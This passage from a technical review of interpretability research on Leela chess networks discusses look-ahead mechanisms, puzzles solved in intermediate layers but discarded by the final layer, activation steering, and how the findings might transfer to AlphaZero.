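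The attention weights also suggest that T82 processes the two lines separately. L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines. Cruz did find such an exchange in positions with two different mates in two, but the finding rests on a few examples, which Cruz composed by hand because Lichess has no suitable puzzles. Information could also pass between the lines without T82 comparing them. T82 sometimes chose neither mate, though in one of those positions it also had attractive rook moves.

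Jenner told Filan about a similar test that the team tried on a few positions and never published. Each position had two first moves that led to a forced mate. The value output still predicted a win when the team intervened on one of these moves, but not when they intervened on both. It therefore seems to depend on whether at least one of the two mates works. A search that keeps only its best result would behave this way, but so would a check for either of two stored patterns.

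### Separate pathways in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation between moves in BT4. They broke the network's attention and feed-forward layers down into features, using transcoders for the feed-forward layers and a comparable method for attention. To find which features most affected a move's probability, they removed each one and ran the network again.

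They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. In positions from real games, the two sets shared an average of 7% of all features in either set, or about 13 of each 100, whereas random choice would give fewer than one. When BT4 was confident of its top move, the overlap fell to 1.6%, or about three features. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but features for the other move by only 2%.

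Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It shows that BT4 builds support for different moves largely separately, and they report one example in which the features also reproduce look-ahead. But the policy output computes each move's logit from only two square tokens, so even a network without look-ahead would probably have fairly separate features. The weak links between the two sets of features also suggest that most of the comparison between moves happens in the final softmax.

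Their main example counts against the idea that BT4 reliably calculates. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 29% and ranks another move higher. Removing White's g2 pawn, which is irrelevant to the mate, raises the probability to 92%. Removing only the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. A procedure that tested whether a move gives checkmate wouldn't depend on that pawn. This is only one position, but it shows that learned associations can outweigh even a one-move calculation.

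### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

Current evidence supports the view that Leela networks use a mechanism more general than a list of tactics but much less general than a search program. Cruz's results make it likely that T82 can process two lines in one pass, but there is little evidence that it compares their outcomes before the final softmax.

Controlling the training data is the most direct way to tell stored patterns from look-ahead, and the critic lists it as one of two ways to get a clear answer. Leela's open data make this possible. A researcher could remove every position in which a bishop refutes the knight sacrifice by dropping back to h6, but keep successful sacrifices and positions where bishops block other checks. A network trained on the remaining data should still play the refuted sacrifice if it relies on stored patterns, and avoid it if it looks ahead. A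 second network, trained with the same number of random positions removed, would serve as a control. Removing progressively broader classes of refutation would then show how far the network generalises.

Testing for internal search requires an intervention that improves a rival line. The patches so far copy information from positions where the moves under study no longer work. One could instead take a position with two candidate lines, A and B, alter it so that B's third move wins a queen rather than a knight, and copy only the activations on that move's target square into the original run. If T82 looks ahead, B's first move should become more likely. If it also compares the lines internally, A's first move should become less likely relative to moves in neither line, not just relative to B's. One could get a first answer without new positions by measuring how each patch in Cruz's experiments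 changes the probability of A's first move relative to those other moves.

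## When the network finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead only on puzzles that T82 solves. But a network could find the right continuation and still give another move a higher probability. Sandmann and colleagues searched for such cases by reading a policy from every layer of T82.

### The logit lens on a Post-LN network

The usual logit lens feeds an earlier layer's tokens directly to the output stage. This fails on T82 because those tokens haven't gone through the later layers' normalisations. In most modern transformers, the lens gives the same result as running the whole network with the later layers' additions set to zero.

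Sandmann and colleagues do the same with T82: they zero the later attention and feed-forward outputs but keep the normalisations. Each remaining step is then

h ← γ · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

Here h is a square's token, sd is the standard deviation of its 768 numbers, and γ is the learned scale, which has a separate factor for each number. The DeepNorm factor α drops out because normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies the whole token.

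Suppose a token had only three numbers, 3, 0 and −3, and the scales in a later layer were 2, 1 and 1. Normalizing the token and applying those scales gives 2.45, 0 and −1.22. The policy output was trained on tokens scaled this way, so without the scaling the first number would count for too little.

The team also drops the learned shifts in the later normalisations, because it counts them too as contributions from those layers. Keeping the shifts changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so this choice has little effect on the results.

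Another method, the tuned lens, trains a small decoder for each layer. But each decoder learns to reproduce the network's final output, so it would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the team wanted to find.

### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the decoded policies are meaningful by having them play chess. Every pair of policies played 200 openings from both sides, always choosing the top move. The team also ran each policy as a bot on Lichess.

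| Policy read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

T82's playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then by only 89 Elo over the next five layers. The last three layers add 1,151 Elo, more than half of it in layer 14. Layer 14 improves T82's play more than any other layer, but it also discards puzzle solutions most often.

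On average, the middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the correlation rises sharply only around layer 12. The policies are about equally concentrated at all depths, so the layers mostly reorder the moves rather than gradually concentrating probability on one.

Even in a puzzle that T82 solves, the right move can lose probability late in the network, as the knight sacrifice on g6 from the earlier sections does. After layer 4, T82 gives 69% to a rook move that attacks the black queen. The sacrifice first becomes the most likely move after layer 9, with 15%. It reaches 53% after layer 12, falls to 33% after layer 13 and ends at 71%.

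### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move when the lens decodes some intermediate layer, but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected these puzzles with the filter from the original look-ahead study, keeping them instead of the solved ones. They also required T82 to assign more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

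In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solver's material balance drops below its starting level at some point in the line, which the team counts as a sacrifice. The right first move is a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, but T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. About 46% of the lines end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

The filter favours sacrifices, so the 87.3% partly reflects how the team chose the puzzles. The unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison, with sacrifices in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones. Judging by the team's later figures, this set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solves, so forgetting would account for roughly two fifths of T82's failures.

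The value output seems to identify the right move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a higher probability of winning after the right move than after the move T82 chooses. But these evaluations come from separate passes through the network, each with a new position as input. In the puzzle position itself, the value output mostly misses the win:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the right move |
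|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The 97.0% is therefore evidence that T82 can recognise the win one move later, not that it has recognised it when it chooses.

The team also checked whether the value output agrees with the policy. If a player picks moves according to the policy, the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

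V(position) = Σ p(m) · V(position after m)

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a win probability of 23.0%, close to the value output's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution, which has an average policy probability of 16.9% and an average win probability of about 76% once played. The two outputs are therefore wrong in the same way, since both imply that T82 will probably not play the solution.

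### One puzzle through the layers

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next turn. Every other move leaves Black losing by more than four pawns, according to Stockfish. These are T82's probabilities for the solution and four other queen moves:

| Policy read after | Takes f1 (solution) | Takes h2 | Takes g3 | To c8 | To d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
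| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

At the input, before any information has passed between squares, a rook move to d2 leads with 41%. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. That is far too early for T82 to have calculated a mate, so the solution probably first takes the lead because T82 gives queen captures high probability in general.

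At layer 12, the solution's probability rises to 88%, while that of the capture on h2, also a check, drops from 23% to 3%. The network now distinguishes the capture that mates from one that only loses the queen. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues linked to look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single attention weight in this head, between the third move's target square and the first's, the solution's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

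The last two layers then reverse this choice, and T82 retreats the queen to c8 instead of capturing on f1. Its own value output gives Black a 0.3% chance of winning after the retreat and 99.8% after the capture.

The team's other five examples vary more than the averages suggest:

| Solution | Highest before the end | After layer 13 | Final | Move T82 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7 | 82.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% | King to f1, 53.0% |
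| Pawn to g5 | 41.9% | 41.9% | 11.2% | Queen to d3, 29.1% |
| Queen takes c8 | 72.8% | 54.1% | 28.7% | Queen takes a7, 63.7% |
| Rook takes g4 | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | Rook to f1, 40.4% |
| Queen takes b1 | 62.9% | 57.0% | 36.0% | Pawn to b5, 36.1% |

In the last row, the solution trails the move played by about a tenth of a percentage point, which counts as forgetting under the definition, just like the fall from 88% to 12%. In the third row, T82 captures something else with the queen instead of playing a queen sacrifice that leads to mate, so the replacement is not always a quiet move.

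### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

T82 might fail these puzzles simply because its look-ahead breaks down. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results resemble those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects:

- Patching the third move's target square has an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, which fades after layer 11.
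- Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, this does more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- A probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

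The team ran these tests on the original T82. They downloaded the game each puzzle came from to supply its history, and gave each altered position the history of the unaltered one. They got qualitatively the same results when they patched the version fine-tuned to ignore history. This is better evidence that the two versions look ahead in the same way than the earlier anecdotes were.

It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the solutions in the intermediate layers. The team first counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 usable puzzles, 85.9% met this condition. They then took the 2,068 of these puzzles in which the solution still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the rest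 of the head.

Cruz had identified four further heads that may take part in look-ahead. Two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, behave like L12H12 on forgotten puzzles, while L11H10 and L11H13 show no visible effect. Zeroing the matching weights in L12H12 and L13H3 together displaced the solution in 44.4% of the puzzles, while zeroing the largest other weight in each head did so in 7.5%.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes, but in more than half of the selected puzzles nobody has shown that the solution depended on look-ahead. Some solutions may have led for the same reason as the queen capture after layer 0. The claim that look-ahead still works in most forgotten puzzles is therefore well supported, but there is direct evidence in only some of them that look-ahead found the solution and a later layer discarded it.

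### Could the decoding mislead?

Researchers get the policy after layer 13 by removing T82's last layer, so T82 itself never plays it. This policy is about 600 Elo weaker than the full network. A weak player that tends to play checks and captures will happen to solve some puzzles that a stronger player misses. It also has many chances to do so, because a puzzle counts as forgotten if the solution ranks first at any intermediate layer.

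Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lens. The patching and ablation experiments measure effects on the final output, and the probe reads the tokens directly. T82 also drops the solution at a fairly specific point. The solution is the top move after layer 13 in 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (44%), and after the attention part of layer 14 in 63.4%, so in most of them it is on top until the last feed-forward part. If these solutions were lucky guesses by weak policies, there would be little reason for them to survive so long.

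To measure how many forgotten puzzles come from luck, one could take independent chess networks about as strong as T82's intermediate policies and count how many of T82's failures at least one of them solves. If the count came close to the number of forgotten puzzles, the intermediate policies' many attempts would explain most of the apparent forgetting. The filter already removes puzzles that the small network Little Demon 2 finds easy, but Little Demon 2 is only one weak player.

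### Concept preference

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that T82 has learned a general preference for safe play, which they call a safety prior, and that this preference overrides the solution. To test this, they needed to measure what each layer's policy favours. They took Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms, such as king safety, and defined a layer's preference for a concept c as the average change in c over its moves:

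preference(c) = Σ p(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before)]

Here p(m) is the probability of move *m* in the policy decoded from that layer. Suppose a position has three legal moves, with these invented changes in the safety of the player's own king, in hundredths of a pawn:

| Move | Change in own king safety | Layer 10 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | −30 | 60% | 20% |
| Rook move | 0 | 30% | 30% |
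| King retreat | +20 | 10% | 50% |
| Preference | | −16 | +4 |

This measures only which way the moves lean, not whether the activations contain the concept.

The team computed preferences in 10,000 positions from engine games. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the last few layers, this preference weakens, and the preference for moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats grows. Many concepts are zero in many positions, so the sizes of preferences for different concepts aren't comparable. The results therefore show how each preference changes across layers, but not which is strongest at the end.

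### Steering against safety

A trend in ordinary positions doesn't show that safety causes the failures in puzzles. For that, the team pushed T82's activations away from safe play and checked whether it then solved more puzzles. They did this in three steps:

1. For each concept and layer, they computed the gradient of the full network's concept preference. This is the direction in which a small change to the tokens raises the preference fastest.
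2. They averaged the gradient over all 64 squares and 10,000 positions from engine games, which gave a single list of 768 numbers, and scaled it to length 1. No puzzles went into this step.
3. They added a multiple of this direction *v* to every square's token: h′ = h + α · L · v, where L is the average length of a token at that layer and α sets the strength.

They tried strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. To keep a lucky choice from inflating the solve rate, they chose the strength using a random half of the 10,000 puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

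The best result came from steering T82 after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The best strength was −0.5, a substantial change that adds a vector half as long as an average token to every square. On all 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that T82 had failed and failed 129 that T82 had solved. The team chose this setting without using the large set of forgotten puzzles. After they removed the puzzles shared with the other set, 8,595 forgotten puzzles remained, and the same setting recovered 71.7% of them.

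Steering after layer 2 worked almost as well. The best concept there was the vulnerability of the opponent's king, with a solve rate of 92.1% and 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the solution's probability barely changed through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. This is some of the best evidence for an override, because steering weakened the removal of a solution the network had already found.

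### How well "safety priors" fits

The steering results establish that T82 has a direction that trades one style of play for another, and that the network favors one of those styles too strongly for these puzzles. It is less clear whether "safety" is the right name for that direction.

The comparison with random directions does little to settle this. The safety concepts did much better than the 50 random directions that Sandmann and colleagues put through the same procedure. But a gradient is by construction a direction the policy is sensitive to, whereas most random directions have little effect on which move the policy ranks first.

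The other Stockfish concepts are a better control, because their directions are gradients too. Many of them also raised the solve rate above the random baseline, though by less. When the team used the data to select from all concepts, layers and strengths, they got a safety-related concept in all 200 splits, and in 180 of them it was the opponent's threats after layer 13.

A concept might also stand in for a type of move. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any direction that favours such moves would help, however risky they are. The team measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes these move types and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that distinguish them better tend to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts still steered clearly better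 than this relationship predicts.

The exception is the safety of the player's own king, the term that sounds most like the hypothesis. It helped only in the last layers, peaked at 90.9%, and did only slightly better than its link with move types predicts. The evidence therefore fits a bias against forcing play better than a bias toward king safety. Stockfish's terms are also stand-ins, since they score the position after a single move and nobody knows which features T82 uses. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they haven't found the mechanism behind the bias. One could test for a bias against forcing play by steering with the gradient of the total probability of checks and captures.

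With steering, T82 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones in the same set. The first group had no decoded solution to restore, so part of the gain must come from making T82 more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice.

The 129 losses are little evidence of how much steering would weaken T82 in ordinary games. There is reason to expect some weakening, because the version of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions became much weaker in whole games. The preference for safe moves may well be right in most positions. If so, the forgotten puzzles result from a rule that usually helps, and a tournament between T82 and its steered version would measure how much it helps.

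### What the training target would have been

If the search that T82 learned to predict also spent most of its visits on the safe move in these puzzles, T82 would be doing what its training rewarded. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search with the original training settings on every forgotten puzzle.

The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. T82's policy gives that move an average probability of 16.9%. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy after layer 13 is closer to the search's answer than the final policy is, as measured by the training loss. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, a target of 93% would make the solution's contribution to the loss −0.93 · log 0.306 = 1.10 after layer 13 and −0.93 · log 0.058 = 2.65 in the final policy.

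This shows that the training objective does not favour the safe move in these positions. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit counts are a noisy target for a network that plays without search, but the target here is almost free of noise and T82 still gets the move wrong.

The remaining explanation is that T82 had too few similar positions to learn from. These puzzles most likely never occurred in its training data, so a rule that works in engine games carries over to positions where it fails. This explanation is uncertain because T82's real targets came from searches guided by an earlier network, which might have found fewer of these solutions. In that case, the real targets in similar positions were worse than the check suggests.

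Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that further training on game results can do permanently what steering does for a single forward pass. They fine-tuned BT4 through self-play, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. This fits the conjecture but doesn't show that an override had weakened.

### What tree search repairs

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine with its default settings and different amounts of search. They found that the engine recovers forgotten puzzles if it can search enough positions, and that it needs less search if it takes its policy from layer 13 instead of the final layer.

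The search rule explains both results. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the value output scores all the alternatives to the solution as lost, so the search rates them nearly equally. If we assume that it rates all moves equally until it has tried the solution, each visit goes to the move with the highest value of P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is its number of visits so far. With the final policy, the search visits the queen move to c8 six times, the queen move to d7 four times and a rook move to d7 twice before trying the solution on the 13th visit. With the policy from layer 13, it tries the solution first.

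After that first visit, the value output rates the new position as a 99.8% win, and the search soon spends most of its visits there. The search can correct the error because the value output is accurate one move later. If the value output were also wrong about the position after the capture, the search would stop exploring that line.

On solved puzzles, by contrast, the engine does better with the final policy than with layer 13's. Using layer 13's policy throughout would therefore speed up the search on forgotten puzzles but slow it down on solved ones, which are almost three times as common under the team's filter.

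## What a result on one Leela network says about others and about AlphaZero

Jenner et al., Cruz, and Sandmann et al. all ran their causal experiments on T82 or its fine-tuned version. A result on T82 can support a claim about another network, such as AlphaZero, if the two networks match in every property the claim depends on.

### Four kinds of claim

Take the finding that T82's choice of first move depends on information at the third move's target square. A researcher could cite it for any of these claims:

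- Existence: some network that people trained to play chess well has learned to look ahead.
- Location: the mechanism sits at the third move's target square and in the attention head L12H12.
- Origin: learning from self-play produces look-ahead.
- AlphaZero: AlphaZero's network looks ahead too.

| Claim | What has to match | T82 | BT4 | Early convolutional Leela network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nothing beyond ordinary training for chess | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
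| Location | The weights themselves | Valid for T82 only | Valid for BT4 only | Valid for that network only, and it has no attention heads |
| Origin | Training regime | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable, with a comparison network |
| AlphaZero | Architecture, training regime, inputs and strength | Weak | Weak | Best available |

One clear case is enough for an existence claim, so it doesn't matter that the network studied is T82 rather than AlphaZero. Critics can still question the measurements or what they mean.

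Claims about where a mechanism is located are the least likely to carry over to another network. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so if someone trained T82's architecture again from different random weights, another head might do the job of L12H12, or several heads might share it. BT4 has 480 heads to T82's 360, and its L12H12 has no special connection with T82's. A claim about a head's role could carry over, such as "a late head moves information from the third move's target square to the first's".

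Where a network stores information about later moves can depend on its architecture. T82 computes a move's logit from the tokens of its starting and destination squares, so information about later moves has to reach one of them to affect the logit. AlphaZero's policy output gives, for each starting square, a number for every direction and distance a piece could move from there. If AlphaZero's network looks ahead in the knight sacrifice on g6, the information may end up at the knight's starting square, and a search for it on g6 could fail.

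Findings about the value output may not carry over to BT4 either. In the networks that Monroe and colleagues trained, including Leela-CF, the value output averages all 64 tokens before it predicts the game's result. T82's value output shortens each token but keeps the squares separate until a later step.

T82 shows that a network can learn look-ahead without playing its own training games. Because it played none, it can't be used as evidence that self-play produces look-ahead.

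For claims about AlphaZero, all four properties in the last row matter:

| Property | T82 | BT4 | Early convolutional Leela network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Different | Different | Similar |
| Training regime | Different: stored search games | Different: stored search games | Same: own self-play |
| Inputs | Similar; the fine-tuned version lacks past positions | Similar | Similar |
| Strength in a single pass | Much higher | Much higher | Adjustable |

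The project kept many copies of the early network from its self-play runs, so a researcher could choose one that solves about as many puzzles as AlphaZero's policy. The later Leela-CNN is less suitable because it is much stronger than AlphaZero's network and Monroe and colleagues don't say which games it learned from.

AlphaZero's architecture makes look-ahead harder but doesn't rule it out. Each convolution moves information by one square. In the knight sacrifice, the locations of the rook on d4 and the king on h8 each need four steps to reach h4, which can happen in parallel. The combined information then needs two steps to reach g6 and at most two more to reach the knight's starting square. Eight steps would be enough, and AlphaZero's network has 20 layers. Longer lines that cross the whole board would leave fewer layers to spare.

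### Results on other networks

The evidence that a result holds across Leela networks is broadest for forgotten puzzles, which intermediate layers solve but the final output gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues applied their logit lens to four more transformers from Leela's public collection, with widths of 256, 512 and 768, depths of 10 and 15 layers, and several training generations. Their plot's caption refers to six networks, probably because it includes T82 and the fine-tuned version. In every network, some of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles were forgotten.

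Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be specific to T82's weights. But Sandmann and colleagues did no patching, ablation or steering on the additional networks, so we don't know whether those networks also look ahead or drop solutions in favour of safe moves. The lens results on these networks also share the method's main weakness, which is that weak intermediate policies can guess the right move by luck.

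Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the override comes from chess, from Post-LN normalisation or from something more general. They argue that training minimises the average error over many positions with one shared set of weights, so any network learns rules that are right on average but can conflict with its calculations in rare positions. This argument also applies to AlphaZero, but we can't use it to predict how often such a rule would override the network's calculations.

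The three main studies of look-ahead amount to evidence from one training run. Their agreement makes a statistical fluke unlikely, but it can't show that a second run would produce the same mechanism. Sandmann and colleagues also reused code from Jenner and colleagues, so an error in that code could affect both studies.

In the closest result on BT4, Lin and colleagues found look-ahead in one example and largely separate features for competing moves. They link this separation to the design of the policy output. If they are right, T82 should also show the separation because its policy output has the same design, but AlphaZero's network would not necessarily show it.

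Researchers have also studied single heads of Maia-3, which has BT4's design but learned from human games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an ablation study by Litman on the version with 5 million weights. One head in that network suppresses aimless knight moves. This function is specific to one kind of move, and the description does not connect it with later moves in a line.

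The AlphaZero result closest to the T82 results is McGrath and colleagues' probing for checkmate threats. For convolutional Leela networks, the closest is probably Poupart's search for planning features. Matching the T82 results would require showing that a network's choice of move depends on information about a later move.

Repeating the T82 experiments on BT4 wouldn't need much computing power. Jenner and colleagues estimate about a day on a fast graphics processor for all of theirs. Cruz needed two days on one consumer graphics card, and Sandmann and colleagues put their main experiments at two to three days on a workstation with two cards. Most of the effort would go into preparation:

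1. BT4 takes past positions as input, so the researcher has to download each puzzle's game, as Sandmann and colleagues did, or fine-tune the network to work without them.
2. The puzzle filter has to run again with BT4 in T82's place.
3. Someone has to sort BT4's 480 heads by piece type, by hand if they follow the T82 study.
4. The counterpart of L12H12 should be chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. Otherwise, picking the best of 480 heads would exaggerate its effect.

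There is some reason to expect the experiments to work on transformers that encode the board differently. Jenner and colleagues point out that, to find the third move's target square, their probe needs only the kind of score that attention computes from queries and keys, without smolgen. A network like CF-240M, which Monroe and Chalmers built without smolgen, could therefore use the same kind of look-ahead. Monroe and Chalmers describe the transformer in the look-ahead study as an older iteration of their own models.

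### Reinforcement learning, imitation or the task

T82 learned from searches guided by another network, so its look-ahead could have come from reinforcement learning, from imitating search, or simply from the demands of chess.

The case for reinforcement learning is that those searches exist only because of a long self-play run, which started from random play and ended with a network whose search could find deep sacrifices. T82 inherited the results. But on this argument, self-play matters only as a source of good training data, and another source might do as well. Monroe and colleagues found that even the type of network that guided the search made almost no difference to a new network's strength.

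A stronger version of this argument is that a network gains something from its own self-play that stored games can't provide. In a self-play run, the search corrects the current network's mistakes, whereas T82 learned from corrections of another network's mistakes. If this difference matters, T80 should look ahead more than T2, which has the same architecture but didn't go through reinforcement learning.

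The argument that T82 learned to imitate search is based on its training target, the visit counts from a search. The search gives the knight sacrifice most of its visits only because it has found the rook's checkmate, so a network that represents the rook move can predict the counts better. But T82's training data included the counts at the root and not the tree below, so it could learn to reproduce a search's results but had no record of the steps to copy.

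Visit counts also show how much of the search went to moves it finally rejected. Representing rival lines as well as the best one therefore helps a network more when it is trained to predict visit counts than when it is trained only on the best move. Cruz's finding that T82 processes two lines at once fits this explanation, but it doesn't exclude the others.

The third possibility is that look-ahead helps a chess network whoever produces its training examples. Strong human players calculate variations, and so does Stockfish, so a network that predicts their moves or evaluations would also benefit from looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues note, as a limitation of their work, that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

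Maia-3 would be a good test of whether the task explains look-ahead, because it takes the players' ratings as input. A researcher could give it the same puzzle with ratings of 1000 and 2500, keeping the weights identical, and compare the effect of patching the third move's target square. If the task does explain look-ahead, the effect should appear at the higher rating, because stronger players find such moves more often.

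T82's history rules out only the explanation that it learned to look ahead because doing so won it training games. It is harder to tell whether T82 learned this by imitating a search or because chess requires calculation, since a search is worth imitating only because chess requires calculation. One could train three networks with the same architecture on the same stored positions, the first to predict the visit counts, the second only the most visited move, and the third only the game's result. If the third also looked ahead, a network could learn to do so without predicting a search's choices. The players in those games used search, so training another network on the results of human games would make the test stricter.

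Which explanation is right matters less for AlphaZero. Its network faced the same task, predicted visit counts and learned from its own games, so all three explanations imply that it looks ahead. The main reasons for doubt are that it is convolutional and plays less well than the Leela network in a single forward pass.

### Other open game networks

Two open Go networks, KataGo and Leela Zero, match AlphaZero's training better than T82 does. Both learned from self-play, and Leela Zero is convolutional, as were KataGo's early networks. But AlphaZero used separate networks for chess and Go, so applying a Go result to its chess network would mean assuming that the result carries over to another game as well as another network.

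*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's value output into interactions between stones on the board. For example, an "AND" interaction between three stones contributes to the evaluation only when all three are present. In the experiments, relatively few interactions had a noticeable effect, but most of these involved many stones, which makes them hard to explain to a player. The analysis helps explain how KataGo evaluates a position, but it doesn't test look-ahead.

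Leela Zero may be more useful for studying look-ahead because of ladders. A ladder is a forced sequence in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other keeps extending it, often across the whole board. One distant stone can decide the outcome. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haoxing Du of how Leela Zero reads ladders. They say the study used the logit lens only to measure how far the intermediate policies differ from the final one.

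DeepMind's searchless chess transformer learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which searches with a different algorithm from AlphaZero's. Testing the transformer for look-ahead could therefore show whether look-ahead depends on predicting visit counts. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead, since it resembles T82 in architecture and strength, but they didn't test this.

Researchers should be able to patch this network square by square, since Monroe and colleagues describe its input as 77 tokens, 64 of which stand for squares. Its strongest versions evaluate every candidate move to choose one, so a researcher would have to measure how a patch changes the evaluation of the right move compared with the others. The network also uses a position encoding designed for text, which treats the board as one long row of squares, so its heads may divide up the work quite differently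 from T82's.

### A design for testing transfer

Comparing networks that differ in several ways at once can't show which difference matters. For example, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes on two Go policy networks, using concepts taken from the comments in 10,000 annotated games. The two networks differ in both architecture and training method, so if a concept is easier to decode from one of them, either difference could be the reason.

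A better design would combine two architectures with two training regimes, for four kinds of network. Leela's open data would make this affordable, because the expensive part, self-play, has already happened:

1. Take the final network of a Leela self-play run that used a transformer. Train a new network with exactly the same architecture on games from the end of that run. This gives one architecture under two regimes.
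2. Do the same with a self-play run that used a convolutional network.
3. Train a further convolutional network on the games from the transformer's run. Together with the new transformer, it gives one regime under two architectures, with identical data.
4. Save copies during training and compare those that solve about the same share of puzzles. Without this step, an apparent effect of architecture could come from strength.
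5. Train each new network at least twice from different random weights, to find out how much the results vary by chance.

All networks should get the same puzzles, chosen so that every network solves them, and the same altered positions. The outcome could be the ratio between the effect of patching the third move's target square and the largest effect among the other squares. In layer 10 of T82, this ratio is about 3.4. Here is what different explanations would predict, with invented numbers apart from that one:

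| Network | Architecture decides | Own self-play adds to look-ahead | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, own self-play | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Transformer, stored games | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Convolutional, own self-play | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Convolutional, stored games | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The convolutional network trained on its own self-play games is the one that resembles AlphaZero. The effect of training could also depend on the architecture. For example, self-play might help only convolutional networks, and a comparison of two transformers would not show this.

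A convolutional network mixes information between neighbouring squares, so the squares around h4 may hold much of the same information as h4 itself. Replacing the activations of h4 alone may then have little effect even when the network looks ahead, and the ratio for single squares could understate look-ahead in convolutional networks. One remedy is to patch three-by-three blocks of squares in all the networks and compare the block around h4 with blocks elsewhere.

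Probes need a baseline for each architecture, too. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex, uses a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on a control

For the control, the study rearranges the contents of the cells in the same random way on every board, then trains a new probe on the agent's activations for the rearranged boards. Suppose a probe scores 95% on one network with a control of 85%, and 85% on another with a control of 60%. Accuracy is lower on the second network but selectivity is higher, at 25 points against 10, so training probably contributed more to the second result.

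Rearranged chessboards would have pawns on the last rank and other impossible features, and a chess network might respond to those unpredictably, so a copy of each architecture with random weights is a safer baseline for chess.

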